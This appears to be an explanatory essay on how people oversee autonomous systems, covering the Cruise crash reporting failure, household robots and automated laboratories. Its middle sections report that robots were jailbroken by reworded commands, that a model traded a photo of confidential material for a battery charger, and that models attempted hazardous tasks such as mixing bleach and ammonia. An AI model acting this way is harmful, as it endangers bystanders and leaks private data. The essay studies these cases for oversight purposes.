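On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. By Cruise's account, the car then classified the collision as a side impact instead of a frontal one. It did not detect that she was underneath. After a side impact the car was meant to clear the road, so it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

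The car's cameras recorded the dragging, but regulators depended on Cruise's staff to tell them about it. The staff met NHTSA by video the next morning. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, they described the crash without mentioning the dragging, and a technical fault stopped that part of the video from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that was supposed to cover events after the crash but again left out the dragging. It gave NHTSA a copy of the full video the same day, but it did not correct the report, and it left the dragging out of another report ten days after the crash.

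Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Gizmodo reports that the lawyers found staff had hoped the video would "speak for itself" and kept quiet when it froze. The lawyers called the company's approach to officials passive and "fundamentally flawed".

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that it, too, had seen only part of the video and had learned of the dragging from another government agency. According to software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the investigation, the department suspended Cruise's driverless licence on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise temporarily stopped all its operations. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports that NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024. Two months later Cruise admitted providing a false record in a federal investigation and agreed to pay a criminal fine of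 $500,000. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that Cruise set up a safety compliance programme and report on it annually.

Two failures led to this outcome. The car misjudged what had happened, and then people at the company withheld what its cameras had shown. Better sensors might have prevented the car's mistake, but not the withholding. NHTSA had video of the decisive evidence within a day, but the written account it received omitted that evidence, so an official who trusted the account had little reason to study the video to the end.

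Even so, the omission lasted only weeks, whereas Volkswagen deceived its regulators for seven years. The crash had happened on a public street and injured someone, and more than one agency was asking about it. A company can do little to remove these advantages that a public place gives oversight.

Staying still after hitting someone can also be the wrong response. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but rolled onto his foot. It stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency crews lifted it off. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's engineers may have made their cars more cautious about moving because of the Cruise accident. If so, a change that would have helped in that accident made this one last longer.

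### What general-purpose robots can do

Robots have improved quickly. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, describes a humanoid that ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. In 2025, the robots' time was more than two and a half hours. Barez also says that the robots now moving into homes and hospitals run on foundation models. A robot of this kind told to clean up a kitchen spill interprets the room and makes its own plan, instead of following a program written for the task.

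A fast race does not show that a robot is safe among people. The robot that raced in Beijing ran in its own lane on a track mapped in advance, with a support crew following in case something broke. A kitchen robot shares its space with people, often with no crew watching what it does.

Rare injuries would be hard to rule out even in ordinary use. Suppose a robot completed 100 real tasks without hurting anyone. By the same calculation as for the cars, this would show with 95% confidence only that its chance of injuring someone was below about 3% per task. At a 3% chance per task, a robot doing ten tasks a day would injure someone about twice a week. Robots have no public record comparable to Waymo's mileage, so nobody can yet make the comparison that Waymo and IIHS made for cars.

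### Poor decisions and misuse

A sensor can measure the force of a collision, but a robot may make a poor decision, such as handing a knife to a toddler, without moving unusually. In a 2026 article in *Science Robotics*, Alexander Robey and colleagues argue that this is why safety training for chatbots does not carry over to robots. A chatbot can refuse some requests whoever makes them, but a robot asked to pour hot water has to notice whether a mug or a hand is below the spout. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarises the three defences Robey and colleagues propose: explicit written rules for the model, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data that shows when an action is unsafe.

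The article also draws on experiments in which researchers got AI-controlled robots to perform harmful tasks using only text. Barez, a co-author of the article, says that the robots refused openly malicious commands but accepted harmful ones once the researchers had reworded them. The experiments show that the safeguards can fail, but they don't measure how often anyone tries to defeat them outside a laboratory.

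Driverless taxis face less of this problem, since a passenger mostly chooses a destination. A robot that takes open-ended instructions gives a malicious user far more ways to cause harm, and its overseer may see only a machine carrying an object across a room. The evidence of misuse is in the conversation, as it was in the Gemini lawsuit, so an overseer has to monitor text to notice the misuse in time.

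A robot's poor decision can also do digital harm. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and gave it errands in an office. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, compared with 95% for people. In a separate test, the researchers offered a robot with a failing battery a charger in exchange for a picture of confidential material on a laptop screen. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused but revealed where the laptop was.

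The picture was blurred, and the researchers doubted that Claude had understood it was confidential. This may have been an error of perception rather than a willingness to give up secrets in exchange for power. Both models are also more than a year old. The test is still informative about oversight because every movement in it was harmless. The robot drove up to a desk and stopped, as it might have done to deliver coffee. A limit on speed or force, or a rule about distance from people, would not have prevented this, and switching the robot off afterwards would not have recalled the picture.

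Barez wants safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. These would help most with collisions, which people already notice most easily. To catch poor decisions, an overseer needs somebody who understands the situation, like the school officials in Austin, and to catch misuse, the overseer needs to know what the user asked for. Misuse can also be harder to correct. Flooded roads don't change in response to a recall, but after a developer sends every robot an update against one deceptive wording, the next user may find another.

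### Public roads and private homes

Barez warns policymakers against treating driverless cars as a model for all robots. Roads have lanes, signals, maps and traffic law, so engineers know much of what to expect and bystanders can tell when a car is misbehaving, for example by running a red light. A kitchen has none of these, so a visitor who sees a robot put a pan in a cupboard cannot tell whether the pan belongs there.

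A home also has fewer witnesses. Other drivers, the police and a school district all reported on Waymo's cars without needing the company's permission. In a home, the only witness may be a toddler or a patient who cannot describe what happened. NHTSA's rule covers vehicles, so it would not require anyone to report that a robot had scalded someone. A hospital might treat the burn without learning that a robot was involved.

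This makes patterns hard to see. Suppose 10,000 household robots each work three hours a day and seriously injure someone once per million hours of work. They would cause about 11 such injuries a year, each in a different home. Each family would know of one accident and might blame bad luck. Only someone who collected all the reports could see that the robots shared a fault.

Responsibility for harm is also less settled for household robots than for Waymo's cars, because Waymo makes the driving software, owns the cars and runs the service. Barez points out that an injury by a household robot could be the fault of the user who gave the command, the company that built the body or the company that trained the model, and that nobody has tested existing liability laws on such cases. Correcting faults may be slower too. Waymo could update its whole fleet at once because it owned every car, but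 a family that has bought a robot may keep it offline or decline the update.

Cameras could make up for some of the missing witnesses. A company that watched every kitchen would notice more accidents, but it would also hold recordings of family life that somebody could leak or steal. It could instead keep only the half-minute before a collision or emergency stop, much as the American rule covers the 30 seconds before a crash. That would preserve evidence of a blow to the head, but not of a robot photographing a bank statement on the kitchen table and sending the picture to a stranger.

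## What automated laboratories show

Automated laboratories usually keep better records than a household robot would, but they are almost as closed to outsiders as a private home. They have no public record comparable to Waymo's mileage and crash reports. Most of the evidence comes from companies and universities reporting trials of their own equipment, so it shows more about what can work than about how often things go wrong.

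### How an agent runs an instrument

Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, in research preview since 27 August 2026, lets an agent operate a device with two basic kinds of command. A "read" command returns a quantity such as a temperature, and a "write" command sets one. Anthropic reports that Claude learned to align a laser this way by making an adjustment, using a camera to see where the beam had moved, and trying again. Claude then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command and no further reasoning.

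A person can read such a script beforehand and test it repeatedly. The script will respond to the same readings in the same way each time, while an agent that works out each step as it goes may respond differently.

The driver also enforces limits on each device. Virginie Ruetten, who images zebrafish at the Janelia Research Campus, says these limits stop an agent from accidentally using so much laser power that it bleaches a sample. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a post on the blog elmerdata.ai, points out that the limits protect the equipment better than the experiment. An agent can stay within every limit and still use up an irreplaceable sample or spoil a comparison between two groups.

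Anthropic plans to make the standard open source after the preview, but the standard's text was not public when the preview began. *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of the trials by the technology company noze, also found no published security model. Outsiders therefore had to rely on the partners' word that the limits worked.

### QuEra's laser

The most detailed trial took place at QuEra, a company whose quantum computers control atoms with lasers. Each laser has to stay at an exact frequency, and a control system holds, or "locks", it there. Vibration or a change in temperature can break the lock, and the computer then stops. An expert needs five to ten minutes to restore it, and has sometimes had to drive to the laboratory at night to do so. A laser can also hold steady at the wrong frequency, which makes it look locked.

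QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how Claude experimented on a test laser, often overnight, and wrote a program to restore the laser's lock. The program reads the instruments, identifies the type of disturbance and applies a remedy. It reports success only if one signal shows a lock and a separate wavelength measurement matches the target.

QuEra disturbed the laser in seven ways, 100 times each, without telling the program what had happened. The program restored the correct lock in 695 of the 700 trials, or 99.3%, and the hardest cases took about 14 seconds. It did not report success in the other five trials, and QuEra traced those failures to a condition of the test rig. The laser also slipped 43 times on its own during the trial, and the program recovered it every time. An earlier script that specialists had written by hand worked 58% of the time, according to noze.

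The lack of false reports matters more to an overseer than the 99.3%. If the program fails and reports it, somebody has to visit the laboratory, but a false report of success could corrupt hours of computing before anyone noticed. By the calculation used earlier for driverless cars, 700 trials without a false report of success give 95% confidence that the rate of such reports is below about 0.43%. That limit applies only to these seven kinds of disturbance.

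A laser is also unusually easy to check and correct. Its correct state is defined by a number that an instrument can measure, and a failed attempt to restore that state normally does no lasting harm, so the program can try again. In that respect, restoring a laser's lock is more like restoring a database than rescuing an overheated reaction.

People still did much of the oversight during development. QuEra's laser expert more than once stopped Claude from pursuing something that looked right but was not. Claude could not diagnose hardware faults, noze reports, and it often waited for approval before steps it considered even slightly risky, so some experiments sat idle overnight. The finished program runs without Claude. Anyone can now read its code to check how it makes decisions, but they still need instruments to find out what the laser is doing.

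In a second task, Claude adjusted 12 interdependent settings to make the laser less noisy. QuEra then compared the result with a specialist's tuning, using an instrument that Claude had not used in its search. The specialist's settings had left extra noise near 220 kilohertz that did not show on the instruments people normally watch. Claude's settings reduced this noise about a thousandfold. An overseer who had treated the specialist's tuning as the standard would have had no reason to look for it.

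### Foam at Genentech and a discarded plate at Carnegie Mellon

When foaming protein samples caused errors at Genentech, Claude blamed the software. According to noze, Claude first tried different settings in the same well (a small cup in a laboratory plate). This stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Researchers had to tell Claude to move to a clean well and mix less, which it then did for the rest of the run.

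The problem was noticed because the machine reported an error straight away, but it was attributed to the wrong cause. Someone reading only the error codes might have made the same mistake, but a person standing beside the plate could have seen the bubbles.

In Carnegie Mellon's trial, researchers set up six faults to test whether the system would refuse to start, for example by removing a plate, turning one the wrong way round or leaving the emergency stop on. The system refused each time, and no device moved. This is encouraging, but a system that missed a third of such faults would still have a 9% chance of blocking all six.

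The agent then measured how a dye's signal changed with its concentration, as a safe substitute for testing a drug. The first curve fitted the data poorly because the strongest solutions had saturated the reading. The agent discarded the plate, halved the highest concentration and ran the experiment again, this time with a good fit. Nobody approved the change, though elmerdata.ai notes that the researchers had designed the system to make this decision and that an expert would probably have made the same one.

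If an AI agent can repeat an experiment until the curve looks good, a faulty method may go unnoticed. Suppose the method has a one-in-five chance of producing an acceptable curve by luck. An agent that tries up to five times has about a 67% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). An overseer can recognise this problem only if the record includes the discarded plates.

At the University of Washington, an agent monitors a reaction that copies DNA and asks the researcher whether to stop it. Both laboratories used the same standard but chose to delegate different decisions.

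### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, made real materials and recorded its measurements but still reached the wrong conclusion. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and take X-ray patterns of the products, while software chooses the recipes and interprets the patterns. In November 2023, its developers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted.

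Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon challenged the results on social media. In January 2024 he and other researchers, including Leslie Schoop of Princeton University, published a reanalysis. Chemistry World's *Are we rushing ahead with AI in the lab?* quotes its finding of "systematic errors all the way through", in both the computing and the experiments. The critics concluded that none of the compounds was new, because the software had misidentified most of them and the rest were already known.

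One source of error was the way atoms are arranged in a crystal. In an ordered crystal containing two metals, each metal has its own fixed positions, while in a disordered one the two share the same positions at random. Both can produce the same strong lines in an X-ray pattern, but the ordered crystal also produces some weak ones. Software that looks only for the ordered compound may match the strong lines, overlook the absence of the weak ones, and report a new ordered compound when the furnace has made a disordered one that was already known.

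Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, but accepted that people could analyse the patterns better. According to *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026), *Nature* later published a formal correction that revised the A-Lab paper's status and acknowledged its limitations.

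These errors could occur without anyone falsifying a measurement. The powders existed, and the X-ray patterns contained enough information for experts to dispute the conclusion. An overseer who investigated only failed experiments would have examined the 17 targets the laboratory missed and overlooked the errors among the 41 counted as successes.

Publishing the data made the mistake much easier to notice. The critics responded within about two months and could trace the mistake to particular steps in the analysis. Correcting the scientific record took longer and depended on specialists choosing to spend time checking another laboratory's results.

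### When repeating an experiment repeats the error

Google has tested a system called VERID that gives overseers more evidence about each step. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes how VERID keeps a digital twin of the liquids and equipment on a robot's workbench. As in Safe-SDL, each set of commands must pass a simulation before the robot runs it. The simulation rejected one plan to lower eight pipette tips into a trough together because the tips spanned 72 millimetres and the trough was only 71.2 millimetres long.

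But the simulation did not reveal a subtler problem. The robot was supposed to halve the concentration of several dyes at each of 11 steps. For most of the dyes, each step reduced the concentration by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. At a factor of 1.45, the dye would be about 60 times weaker after 11 steps instead of 2,048 times.

The agent noticed the discrepancy and suspected poor mixing. A person then watched side-view video and found a more specific cause. The tips were working at the very bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected, and some were pressed against the floor and partly blocked. Raising the tips and mixing across the full depth of the liquid brought each step close to a factor of two.

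In another experiment, the agent itself found out why one of eight pipette channels appeared to deliver about 28% less dye than the others. Robots had used the other seven to mix concentrated dye beforehand, and a film left inside their tips was adding extra dye. The agent tested this by leaving a different channel out of the mixing, and the apparent shortfall moved to that channel. If it had repeated the original run, the same channel would have looked faulty every time.

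These experiments used food colouring and water, so the researchers knew roughly what the results should be. With a new drug, an overseer might not know whether an odd reading was a pipetting error or a discovery.

### AutoLabs and the need for an expert

An overseer can also look for mistakes before the robot starts. AutoLabs, developed at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a scientist's request into instructions for a chemistry robot and checks them against a list of common errors. Researchers tested 20 versions of the system, ten times each, on five experiments of increasing complexity. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the physical robot could fully carry out two of the five.

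The system's results improved considerably when it worked with an expert engineer, but the engineer still missed some errors, including omitted stirring speeds, caps assigned to the wrong plate and an unwanted delay that disabled a timed experiment. When people without that expertise answered the system's questions, the results were less accurate than when it worked alone. A rule that requires human involvement but not expertise could therefore make such a laboratory less reliable.

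The necessary experts may also become harder to find. Leonel da Silva and colleagues worry that young scientists who work only in automated laboratories will never learn how a pipette feels when something is wrong.

### Can AI recognise laboratory hazards?

An AI system must be able to recognise hazards to check experiments for danger. LabSafety Bench tests this with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios. Gaulin reports in *New AI Safety Benchmarking Reveals Major Risks in Experimental Decision-Making* that none of the 19 models tested scored above 70% at identifying hazards, and that several scored below 50% on improper use of equipment. Those models are older than the ones now running instruments, so current models may score higher.

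A model may also fail to avoid a hazard it knows about. In September 2026, testers asked Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to carry out four hazardous tasks with robot arms, including pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup, a mixture well known to produce toxic gas. The models attempted 158 of the 160 trials, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*.

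Laboratories can use cameras to look for dangers that develop during an experiment. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that combines ordinary, depth and infrared cameras with an AI model that interprets their images. The system looks for fires, people who may have had an accident and people without protective equipment. It can sound a warning, message staff and direct mobile robots away from a fire, because their lithium batteries could make it worse.

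On data from one automated laboratory with three mobile robots, Chemist Eye scored 88% at spotting possible hazards and 95% at making decisions. If the second figure applies only to hazards it has spotted, Chemist Eye would respond correctly to about 84% of all hazards.

The average is a poor guide to how well the system would handle a particular danger. A laboratory might tolerate a system that missed one in eight people without goggles, since colleagues could notice those it missed. But it would still need smoke detectors if the system missed one fire in eight. A camera also cannot show whether a clear liquid is the one named on its bottle.

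### A fixed assay and an open-ended synthesis

Oversight works best for a fixed assay, a test that follows the same procedure each time, on a machine with plenty of sensors. Engineers know the volumes, positions and timings in advance, so they can catch many mistakes by simulating the run first. Staff can also include a control, a sample whose correct result they already know. If a control containing 1 milligram of protein per millilitre reads 0.7, the overseer knows something is wrong even if the agent reports no problem.

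Finding the cause of an error is harder, as the bubbles and pipette tips showed. Tetsuwan Scientific, another partner in Anthropic's preview, measured 9,143 dispensed portions of liquid to study its pipetting. About a third of the variation came from evaporation at the edges of the plates, according to elmerdata.ai. The laboratory can test such explanations by changing one condition at a time, and can usually correct a bad result by repeating the assay if enough of the sample remains.

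An open-ended synthesis has no known result to check against. An overseer may foresee a collision or a dangerous temperature, but not necessarily what the reaction will make. Even an overseer who correctly predicts the product may not be able to tell its purpose, because many steps in chemistry are dual-use. A burst flask is easy to notice, but an unexpected compound can be mistaken for the intended one, as happened at the A-Lab.

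Investigators can still trace an outcome to its source if the laboratory keeps the product, the raw measurements and a record of every change to the recipe. Scientists can only partly correct a mistake, because they can withdraw a false claim about a compound but cannot recover the ingredients or undo anyone's exposure to it.

### In-house and remote laboratories

Staff in an in-house laboratory can inspect the equipment and ask colleagues what an experiment is for, which helps them most in foreseeing mistakes and working out who or what caused them. Staff who are present can also correct many physical problems themselves. When a camera detected bubbles in a tube, Tetsuwan's system asked a person to carry the tube to a centrifuge and back. elmerdata.ai points out that Anthropic's account described the agent finding the centrifuge and sending it commands, but left out the person. A remote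 client who read only that account would not know that someone had handled the sample.

A remote laboratory can produce far more data without making attribution easy. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs a robotic laboratory in Boston, used GPT-5 to help design more than 36,000 experiments on making a protein. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that people chose the goal and the limits, and GPT-5 worked out the details. The cost fell to $422 per gram, from the previous record of $698.

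The largest improvement came after GPT-5 gained access to the internet and data-analysis tools. At the same time, Ginkgo switched to better DNA and improved the cell extract used in the reactions. Although the project produced about 150,000 data points, no one could tell from that improvement alone how much each change had helped.

A laboratory that serves many clients can notice shared faults more easily. Suppose a pipette delivers 5% too little, and individual control readings normally vary by 10%. For a client with four controls, the shift in their average would be no larger than ordinary chance variation. If the laboratory combined the controls of 40 such clients, the shift would be more than six times the expected chance variation in their average. The laboratory could combine them only if the controls were comparable and its contracts allowed it.

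The laboratory can then stop the faulty pipette for every client at once, but it still has to correct the results it has already delivered. Ginkgo's project averaged about 200 experiments a day. At that pace, a fault that lasted 30 days would leave about 6,000 results to recheck, and the clients would have to work out which of their later decisions had relied on those results.
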